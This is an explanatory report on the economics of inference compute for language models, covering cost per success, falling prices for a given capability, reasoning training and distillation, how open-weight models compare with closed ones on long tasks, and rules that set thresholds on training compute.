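The cost model describes a data centre that serves many users at once. Someone running a model for a single user on their own computer can't share each fetch of the parameters across many requests. Sadhukhan and colleagues accept that smaller models may be the better choice there.

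Sparse attention could also change the result. It lets each new token read only a limited part of the cache, so the work of generating an answer grows in proportion to its length instead of the square of its length. Finding the most relevant earlier tokens exactly is too slow, so the researchers tested a version that groups tokens into blocks and picks the most promising blocks. They estimate that it would let Qwen3-0.6B process about 26 times as much work on the same hardware, the largest gain of any model size they tested. Larger models gained too, but less. With sparse attention, models with 4 billion parameters or fewer were again the best choice over a wider range of budgets, so the finding against small models depends partly on the attention design, which developers can change.

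Adding hardware doesn't necessarily make one long answer arrive sooner. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured models on up to four Nvidia GH200 chips. Splitting a 14B model across four chips made it only 1.7 times as fast on average, so each token used more than twice as much chip time. A 1.5B model ran slower when split than on one chip, probably because the chips spent too much time waiting for one another. With a small model and spare chips, it would be better to run a separate attempt on each chip. These results are preliminary and come from one set of mathematics problems, but they suggest that it is easier to use extra hardware to run more attempts than to speed up reasoning.

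### What a token costs

Most users pay for tokens, not chips, and the price depends on the kind of token. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) gives OpenAI's rates for GPT-6 Sol: $2 per million tokens of new input, $0.20 for input the system has already stored, and $10 for output. (Storing input costs $2.50 per million.)

An agent rereads its history every round, so most of its tokens are stored input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) analyses coding runs in which 90 to 94 per cent of the tokens were stored input and only about 3 per cent were output. At the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the output still accounted for at least half of the spending.

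At GPT-6 Sol's rates, 10 million tokens in roughly this mix cost about $5, while 10 million output tokens cost $100. Runs can therefore differ widely in cost under a budget that counts every token equally, like the one in McFadyen and colleagues' study. An agent that thinks at length before each action will cost more than one that acts quickly and often, even if both stop at the same token limit.

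### Cost per success

A low price per attempt is worth little if most attempts fail. A better measure is the cost per success, which Irregular also tracks. METR credits the formula to *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025):

cost per success = c/p

where c is the cost of one attempt and p its chance of success. It is the average amount a user spends to get one correct answer if the attempts are independent. Suppose an attempt costs $0.10 with a cheap model and $1 with an expensive one.

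| Task | Cheap model succeeds | Cost per success | Expensive model succeeds | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 5% | $2 | 40% | $2.50 |
| Harder | 0.5% | $20 | 20% | $5 |

The cheap model is the better buy as long as the price ratio is larger than the ratio of success rates. On the easier task, the expensive model costs ten times as much but succeeds only eight times as often, so the cheap model is the better buy. On the harder task, the expensive model succeeds 40 times as often, so it is worth the higher price.

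If someone has to check every attempt at a cost of v, the cost per success becomes (c + v)/p. A $0.50 check raises the cost per success on the easier task to $12 for the cheap model and $3.75 for the expensive one, which reverses their ranking.

The cost per success, like the compute multiple, is finite only if the model sometimes succeeds. METR notes that new models seem to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price, so comparing costs at a fixed score can't measure all of their progress.

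### How quickly the price falls

A weaker system becomes a more practical substitute for a stronger one as the price of a given capability falls. Researchers agree that this price is falling but disagree widely about how fast. Some track the price per token, while others track the price of completing a task, which also depends on how many tokens a model needs.

Epoch AI estimated that the price per token at the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), Epoch researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman also accounted for the number of tokens used. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and puzzles. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold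 a year.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT FutureTech, also measured the cost of running a whole test. It combined benchmark scores and token counts with archived prices and kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and software tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

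*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute, found a much slower fall in price. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks, then calculated how the list price per token changed for models of the same capability.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
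| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a test at a fixed score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at fixed capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu estimates that prices fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. An August 2026 version of the paper reported a faster decline, partly because prices for the final month came from a different source. The November version removes that month and finds no decline between January and July 2026. It also withdraws the earlier result for the price of completed tasks, because the data did not establish whether that price rose or fell.

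The estimates disagree partly because they track different prices. Emberson and Roodman track what a buyer would pay by always switching to the cheapest adequate model, whereas Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, so differences in tokens per task, the models covered and the period must also contribute. Zhu's data on completed tasks include just 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest costs, so they can't refute its estimate.

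The fixed-score estimates are more relevant to someone who wants a particular result at the lowest price. But they probably overstate the savings in ordinary use, because developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and few companies change models every time a cheaper one appears.

Prices fall fastest for new capabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman found prices fell 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reached a given score, and 32 per cent a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest. One possible reason is that the first company to offer a capability can charge a high price until competitors catch up.

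Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. As of November 2025, many of the best-value models at low and medium cost were open-weight, while the models with the lowest error rates were mostly closed. The gap between open and closed models on that test therefore appeared mainly at larger budgets.

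### Two models at equal spending

A comparison from Epoch AI shows that the gap between two models can be smaller in money than in tokens. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini scored about 27 per cent in April 2025, using high reasoning effort and 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with low effort and 5 million tokens. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only by a factor of about three, so each of its tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

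These figures give the budgets at which the two models score the same. We can estimate the gap at equal budgets by assuming that o4-mini's score rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Both models use the same | o4-mini's output tokens | o4-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of output tokens | 5 million | about 18% | 27% | 9 |
| Money | about 14 million | about 22% | 27% | 5 |

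At equal spending, the model with cheaper tokens is still behind, but by about half as much as at equal tokens. This ratio assumes the line is straight over this range, but it doesn't depend on the assumed 10 points, because a steeper or flatter line changes both gaps by the same factor.

Both models have long had successors, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 by November 2026. A more recent cheap model compares far better with an expensive older one. Pplware reports that o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for an average of $0.30 each, and that GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score less than 18 months later for $0.0004 each. The price of one o3 answer would therefore buy about 725 from Luna. That is a much larger fall in price than 13-fold a year would produce, but close to the result of six quarters at the initial rate of 66 per cent a quarter.

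At equal spending, Luna could answer each question hundreds of times. Coverage would be a poor measure of the benefit, because the questions are multiple choice and hundreds of random guesses would almost certainly include the right answer. The extra answers could raise Luna's score only if a vote or a good judge chose among them.

Among models closer to the present frontier, lower token prices may not be enough to close the gap. In AnalogLayoutWorld's circuit-layout tests, GLM-5.3 scored well below GPT-6 Astra despite using about three times as many tokens. With the same mix of tokens, GLM-5.3's price per token would have to be less than about a third of GPT-6 Astra's just for its runs to cost less.

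### Spending more on a task or taking on a larger one

Bills for AI agents can rise because the agents do more work or because they spend more on the same work. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour. An agent that does a one-hour job for $5 and a ten-hour job for $50 costs 5 per cent as much as the person in both cases. If it instead spends $50 on the one-hour job to improve its chance of success, it costs half as much as the person.

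Spending more on an agent to do the same job is worthwhile only until it costs more than hiring a person. Spending can keep rising without reaching that limit if the agent takes on longer jobs, provided that its cost rises no faster than the person's.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* asks whether agents' costs have grown along with the length of the tasks they can do. If costs grew faster than task length, agents might be able to do long jobs only at prices few people would pay.

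Redwood Research tested whether agents' horizons have grown mainly because developers spent more for each hour of human work. It counted a success only if the agent stayed below a set fraction of the human cost, and defined the horizon as the longest task that an agent has more than a 50 per cent chance of completing within that limit. The limits ranged from a quarter to one thirty-second of the human cost. The lowest allows about $3 for a task that takes an hour for a person paid $100 an hour. Horizons grew just as fast under these limits, which suggests that higher spending was not the main cause.

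Models complete few of the longest tasks, and those they complete are probably the cheaper ones. Redwood Research acknowledges this but argues that only successes extend the horizon, so the cost of successful long tasks is what matters. A user also pays for the failures. At a 50 per cent success rate, this doubles the cost per success if failed runs cost as much as successful ones. The cost per success is higher still if failed runs continue until the budget is gone.

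This result can be reconciled with the finding that higher spending accounts for about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, because that benchmark has a fixed set of short questions, and extra money could only buy more reasoning about them. Gundlach and colleagues found that spending explained much less of the progress on mathematics problems and software repairs. AISI's long cyber runs cost only about $10 on average at 50 million tokens, which also suggests that money is not yet the main limit on such work. If so, a competitor with a weaker agent can't close most of the gap on long tasks by matching the stronger agent's budget.

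## Whether the ability to use extra compute spreads to weaker systems

A competitor could instead train its own model to make better use of long inference runs. This is more likely to work if the stronger system's advantage comes from a training method, which the competitor can copy, than if it comes from scale, which is expensive to match. The GIM results hint that method matters, since a model's release date was a better predictor than its ability of how much it gained from longer thinking.

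### How a model learns to reason at length

The main method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem and the program marks them. The training software then makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. A common rule gives each solution the weight

A = r − r̄

where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average of r over all the model's solutions to that problem. Nobody has to demonstrate good reasoning. If solutions that include a check of the working are right more often, the model comes to check its working more often. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a study from Microsoft, note that chains of thought can grow much longer during this training.

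The rule works less well for weak models. If every solution to a problem is wrong, r and r̄ are both 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that writes 16 solutions to a problem gets at least one right 56 per cent of the time if each has a 5 per cent chance of being correct, but only 1.6 per cent of the time if each has a 0.1 per cent chance. A weaker model therefore learns less about hard problems from the same method, so scale still matters even when everyone knows it.

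Distillation avoids this obstacle. A developer collects reasoning written by a stronger model, usually keeps only the solutions with correct answers, and trains the weaker model to reproduce them token by token. The weaker model sees complete solutions to problems it would never have solved, and the developer avoids most of the computation that reinforcement learning needs. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) cites an experiment in which just 1,000 training examples were enough to produce a model that improved with longer thinking.

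Distillation can also improve a small model more than search does. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a 7B model trained on R1's reasoning did far better on AIME24 with one answer per problem than an ordinary 7B model did with search guided by a 72B judge. But someone has to train the teacher model first, and the developer of a closed model can withhold its reasoning.

### What reasoning training is worth

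Epoch AI estimated the "compute-equivalent gain" from reasoning training, which is how many times more ordinary training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without it. For OpenAI's models, its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to benchmark scores and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. They then divided that figure by the estimated training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

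On GPQA Diamond, the gain from reasoning training was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more compute to train. If so, a lagging developer that learns the method can get the benefit of roughly ten times the training compute by using at most a fifth more. This is a strong reason to expect the ability to spread, at least on mathematics and science tests.

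The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about which model each reasoning model started from. It also combines the benefits of reasoning training and longer thinking. To separate these, Epoch AI compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, assuming the later model was the earlier one plus reasoning training. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain is tenfold, each multiplies the equivalent compute by about three.

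This split overstates the gain from training, because even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ord corrected for this with the same data by drawing a line through the newer model's scores at different token counts and measuring how far below it the older model fell. That distance is the gain from training when both models write the same amount.

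| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the hardest problems in that collection, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord credits the training with teaching the model to use such long chains productively, and the data contain no score for the older model at that length, so they don't show that longer answers alone would have produced the 28-point gain. The table suggests that most of the benefit of training comes through extra inference compute. A follower can copy the training cheaply, but its users will still pay for the extra tokens on every question.

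Ord's figures cover one pair of models from one company. When he used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, the gain at equal tokens was still the smaller part of the total.

### Better reasoning at the same length

A newer model can reason better without reasoning for longer. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, gave 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems to OpenAI's o1-mini and its successor, o3-mini. At medium effort, o3-mini was more accurate in every area of mathematics tested, yet the two models used almost the same number of reasoning tokens on the problems they solved.

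Raising o3-mini from medium to high effort more than doubled its reasoning tokens but added only about 4 points to its score. Much of the increase in tokens was on problems it could already solve at medium effort.

Ballon and colleagues also found that longer answers were less likely to be right. After controlling for subject and difficulty, they found that each extra 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini and 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort. They take the smaller drop as evidence that the newer model overthinks less, but they also suggest that models may write more on problems they can't solve.

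A follower that copies only the use of long chains of thought would therefore miss part of the improvement. We can't tell from the comparison whether that part came from better training or a better starting model, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model. Both are in its cheaper "mini" line, so the improvement evidently didn't require a very large model.

### Ordinary models with many attempts

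If reasoning training mainly makes a model's good attempts more frequent, a conventional model given enough attempts should come close to a reasoning model. Balachandran and colleagues tested this with four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and five reasoning models, including o1 and R1. The eight sets of tasks covered mathematics, science, calendar planning, mazes, maps and two classic search problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of points.

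One study compared the best model's average score on one attempt with the weakest model's score when a question counted as solved if any of five attempts was correct. On GPQA Diamond, the weakest model, GPT-4o, came within 3.5 percentage points of the best, and on the map questions it came within 5.5. The gap remained large on both search problems and both sets of mathematics problems.

The two small gaps are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because both tests are multiple choice, and five random guesses among four options include the right one 76 per cent of the time. The mathematics and search problems are a better test of whether extra attempts can replace reasoning training, because they need an exact answer or a full solution, which is much harder to guess. The results on those problems suggest that five attempts can't replace that training.

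Giving a weaker model many more attempts helps on some tasks. With up to 256 attempts, GPT-4o's score on small travelling-salesman problems rose from 42 to 95 per cent, nearly matching o1. On AIME 2025, its score rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts. On large travelling-salesman problems, it barely improved, even though 256 attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each could use up to about a million tokens per problem.

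Each model also revised its wrong answers after reading critiques. The same model wrote the critiques, with access to the right answer but instructions not to reveal it. o1 gained more from this feedback than from fresh attempts, but the reverse was true for GPT-4o on AIME, perhaps because it was worse at finding the flaw in a mathematical argument. Reasoning training may therefore improve a model's use of feedback as well as its first answer, which would help explain why repeated short attempts at agent tasks are a poor replacement for one long run.

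R1 is the clearest sign in the study that the ability to use extra compute can spread. Its weights are public, and it performed well across the tasks, as did o1 and o3-mini. It beat both on the larger of the two mathematics collections.

### New abilities or easier sampling

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that the methods of the time gave models no fundamentally new patterns of reasoning. On this view, training makes a model more likely to produce reasoning that the base model could already produce occasionally.

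The evidence comes from coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. After training, a model usually solves more problems in one attempt, but the base model solves as many or more when both get a very large number of attempts. For example, suppose the base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 0.2 per cent of the time. Training raises the first figure to 80 per cent and lowers the second to 0.02 per cent, because the model now concentrates on approaches that suit the first problem.

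| Attempts at each problem | Average coverage, base model | Average coverage, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 34% | 50% |
| 100 | 59% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 59% |

If real training works like this, it reduces the number of attempts needed on problems that the base model can already solve. On the first problem, one attempt by the trained model does about as well as 15 by the base model. A weaker developer with a reliable checker could get the same result by sampling more, and could narrow the difference further by adopting the training method. Neither step would produce solutions that its own base model can't reach, so the developer with the best base model would have the lasting advantage.

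*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes that the limit is permanent. It attributes the limit to the learning rule, under which a model learns nothing from problems for which it produces no correct solution. Standard training therefore can't extend the model's abilities to problems just beyond its reach. A curriculum arranges training problems so that success on some makes others solvable, and the paper argues that this can give a model abilities its base model lacked. It proposes testing whether the trained model solves problems that the base model can't when both get the same large number of attempts.

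As with other measures of coverage, lucky guesses can raise the base model's apparent limit on that test, and repeated failure doesn't prove that a solution is beyond it. GPT-4o failed on large travelling-salesman problems even with 256 attempts, which shows that the limit can be out of practical reach, whether or not a million attempts would succeed.

Two possible causes of the limit, according to the 2025 paper, are poor exploration and training without repeated interaction with an environment. Agents do interact with an environment, so training models on long agent runs may add abilities that the 2025 experiments couldn't have revealed. If so, a developer's advantage would come from having many realistic training environments and the compute to use them, which are harder to copy than a published learning rule.

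Distillation is outside this argument. Its solutions come from another model, so they can contain steps that the weaker model would never have produced.

### When the training doesn't cover the task

Learning to reason at length on some tasks doesn't guarantee the same skill on others. In the Microsoft study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched o1 on some tests but fell behind on the search problems and the broader mathematics collection. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. They barely improved at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Developers may have had no easy way to reward good answers on those two tasks.

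Javanmard and colleagues show how gaps in training can make extra thinking harmful. They study a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learns to estimate the weights in a linear equation from examples. It trains by giving direct estimates. In use, it can feed each estimate back in and refine it over k steps. When the new task resembles the training tasks, the average squared error is at most about

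d·(1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of examples in each training prompt, and H measures hardness. H is large when the task depends on some feature that varies very little, because the model then sees little evidence about that feature.

Under the formula, extra thinking can replace training. On a hard task with H = 99, cutting the bound a hundredfold takes about 7 steps with n = 40 examples and about 13 with n = 20. A model with half the examples therefore needs roughly twice the steps, and this kind of exchange would let a weaker system catch up.

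But each step works only if training prepared the model for the features that matter. A step multiplies the remaining error in each feature by about 1 − λ/γ, where λ is how much the feature varies in the new task and γ is roughly how much it varied in training. If the two match, a single step removes the error. If λ is three times γ, the factor is −2, so the model overcorrects and the error doubles in size at every step. Javanmard and colleagues conclude that the best preparation is training on diverse, relevant and hard tasks. Their setting is far simpler than an agent run, but it illustrates why a weaker system may learn to write long chains of reasoning and still get worse when it uses them on unfamiliar work.

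### Open-weight models on long tasks

Open-weight models show how far the ability to use extra compute has spread, and part of their progress seems to come from better methods. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tested models on 500 customer-service scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B averaged 14.4 per cent and the newer Qwen3.5-27B averaged 27.8 per cent, a larger improvement than the researchers would expect from the difference in size. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 45 per cent. The study didn't vary inference compute, so it shows only that a newer generation of open-weight models can improve a lot and still trail a closed model.

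The difference is clearer on long tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, compares GLM-5.2 with three closed models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
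| OTIS Mock AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting whole programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 had evidently learned to reason well enough for short, hard questions. But scores on the first two tests are close to the maximum, so those tests couldn't show much of a gap even if one existed. Familiarity with the tests might also help explain the pattern, because the mathematics and science tests are public and PortBench is private, but it can't explain the result on ExploitBench, which is also public.

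None of these scores shows how performance changes as the compute budget grows. A useful test would compare an open-weight and a closed model that do equally well on short runs. If the open-weight model's scores level off at a smaller budget, the closed model has an advantage that short runs don't reveal. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models' scores on cyber tasks rose faster with added compute, but they tested no open-weight models.

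AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 come closest to this comparison. On 70 short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, each run could use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the long attack.

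Both open-weight models fell further behind closed models when the task got longer. This is consistent with closed developers having an extra skill in sustaining long runs. AISI calls this the weaker part of its evidence because it has few simulated networks, though the results were broadly similar on the other networks. AISI also couldn't tell whether the models lacked the technical skill for a particular step or the ability to plan and keep going.

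Knowing where each run stopped would help separate these explanations. Most runs should stop at the same step if the model lacks a skill, but at many different steps if mistakes accumulate. AISI reports the average over ten runs, which can flatten in either case. Because the task and the budget changed together, the results also don't establish that GLM-5.2 would fall behind Opus 4.6 on the short tasks if both had more tokens.

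Whether spending more on a weaker model can make up for its disadvantage depends on why it gets stuck. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 71 DeepSeek runs. Some of those 71 runs should get further if accumulated mistakes stop DeepSeek's model, but they will probably all stop in the same place if it lacks a necessary skill.

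*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested smaller budgets and found that the open-weight Qwen3-235B reached a plateau on search tasks at 112,000 tokens, meaning that larger budgets brought no statistically reliable gain. But the only larger budget in this test was 128,000 tokens, 14 per cent more, and the test used 189 tasks. With so small an increase and so few tasks, a slow improvement could easily go undetected.

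*When Agents Slow Down* found that all four of its agents slowed down on long runs. They ran on Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 produced curves of the same general shape. These results are a reason not to treat flattening as a weakness of followers.

On one packing puzzle, continuing a single run of Kimi K2.7 improved results faster than restarting would have, up to 38 million tokens. At a budget of 100 million tokens, three runs of about 33 million each beat one long run by 264 Elo points, so they would find the better solution about 82 per cent of the time. A follower's model can evidently work productively over tens of millions of tokens on some problems. But the puzzle scores every solution, so the agent can always check whether it is improving, while an agent attacking a network gets much less guidance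 between milestones.

Followers can also copy the software around a model, which is easier than copying its training. On the same puzzle, better software saved Kimi K2.7 compute on short runs but gave it no lasting advantage on long ones. The researchers gave the model a program called AdaEvolve, which keeps a population of solutions and has the model modify them. At about 100,000 tokens, not counting stored input, Kimi with AdaEvolve led the ordinary Kimi agent by more than 300 Elo points. The ordinary agent caught up at about a million tokens, and the two were nearly level at 3 million.

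## What this means for who has advanced capabilities

A developer that copies a training method or agent software saves the cost of inventing it, but someone still has to buy the compute for every run. Inference compute therefore affects the gaps between leading and following developers, between closed and open-weight models, and between users with large and small budgets, and these gaps may not all change in the same way.

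### Paying for capability at every use

In his 2025 Forethought essay on inference scaling and AI governance, Toby Ord starts from this recurring cost. When a developer improves a model with more training, it pays once and every user gets the better model, but longer inference runs help only those who pay for them.

Users with more money can then buy better answers. Ord noted that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version that used the most inference compute. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research later measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on cyber tasks at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, a user who can afford 10 million tokens is about ten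 months ahead of one who can afford only 2 million, with the same model.

Ord also expected new capabilities to arrive more gradually. The chips used to train a frontier model can later run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates millions. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1 per cent as many. The first systems to match people at some job might even cost more than employing people to do it.

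Ord argued that open-weight models would also matter less, because their developers give away the trained model but not the compute needed to run it. So far, though, running costs have been a reason to choose open-weight models, at least at their developers' advertised prices. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a second pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, and other providers may charge more.

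The cost matters most to those with many tasks. Ord's rough formula for the compute a model uses over its lifetime, leaving out post-training, is

C ≈ N·D + d·N·I

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers and I the tokens per answer. With a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, answering overtakes training after 10 billion answers. A popular service that multiplied I by 10,000 would need an impossible amount of hardware. Someone with 1,000 important questions could do it and still generate only a thousandth as many tokens as the training data contains.

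### Rules based on training compute

This possibility is awkward for laws that single out models by training compute. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁶. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴. Ord's worry is that a model below the threshold could perform like one far above it if someone gave it enough inference compute. His rule of thumb is

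effective orders of magnitude = orders of training compute + 0.7 × orders of inference compute

Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with nearly 10²⁷.

Ruiloba Portilla tested the worry in a project for MIRI's governance fellowship and concluded that thresholds remain useful. Ruiloba Portilla disagrees with Ord but uses the same exchange rate, in which 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute (Ord gives the inverse, about 0.7). At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 25 times the inference compute to match a 10²⁵ model, 630 times to match a 10²⁶ model and 16,000 times to match a 10²⁷ model.

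Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree about how far anyone can go along this scale. Ruiloba Portilla's figure comes from a single step, between models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, and scores in the data stop rising beyond a certain number of tokens. Ord called such plateaus the main limit on his argument but thought developers were quickly overcoming them. His example was OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Those are two different models, so the example doesn't show that one model can use 10,000 times its normal amount. The evidence supports a jump of one order of magnitude on some tasks, but the jump of three orders is still speculation.

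Even one order of magnitude is enough to matter for a law that sets a threshold on training compute, and better training methods add to the problem. In Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Capabilities Index but falls below the EU's threshold, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. The original GPT-4 scores 126 but is above the threshold, with 2.1 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scores higher with less training compute partly because of reasoning training and the longer answers it makes possible, and partly because of ordinary progress in algorithms and data.

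Counting inference compute towards the threshold wouldn't easily fix this, because the total would depend on what each user does with the model. Ord instead suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose training lets them benefit from long runs. He concedes that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear.

### Turning inference into training

Leading developers can also use inference compute to train better models, which may matter more for their lead than anything users do. Ord compares this to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through thousands of possible continuations improved on those suggestions. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search, ran a new search with the improved network, and repeated the cycle.

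After 40 days, the program had an Elo rating of about 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it was still rated 3,055, roughly the level of a professional. Training had moved part of the benefit of search into the network, where using it took almost no compute.

If the same cycle works for language models, a developer with more chips can use them to gain a lasting advantage, rather than one that takes extra compute at each use. Ord thought the cycle might fail in many ways, such as levelling off after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence that developers use it: models are getting smaller for their training compute, and they are getting cheaper to run, which makes it easier to generate training data. According to Ord, the EU's rules require oversight only once a developer deploys a model, so a developer could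 get well ahead this way without outsiders knowing.

### Why low-budget models might converge on the frontier

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that no such advantage will last. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit equally.

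The comparison uses training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Gundlach and colleagues take a standard equation for it:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is effective training compute and 1.7 is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses. Since $1,000 buys about 10²⁰ operations at the start, the meek developer's loss exceeds the leader's after t years by

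0.85·(3.92^(−0.155·t) − 14^(−0.155·t))

Better chips and algorithms alone multiply effective compute by 3.92 each year, and the leader's rising spending brings its yearly growth to 14 times. The gap widens for about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader gets diminishing returns while the meek developer still gains a lot from shared progress. With an older equation for loss, the gap widens for about ten years.

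The table tracks both developers' loss and shows separately the part that compute can remove. The last column doesn't come from the paper and assumes that a model's error rate per step on a long task is small and proportional to its removable loss, so halving that loss doubles the length of task the model can complete.

| Years | Leader's spending | Removable loss, $1,000 model | Removable loss, leader | Gap | Ratio of task lengths |
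|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |

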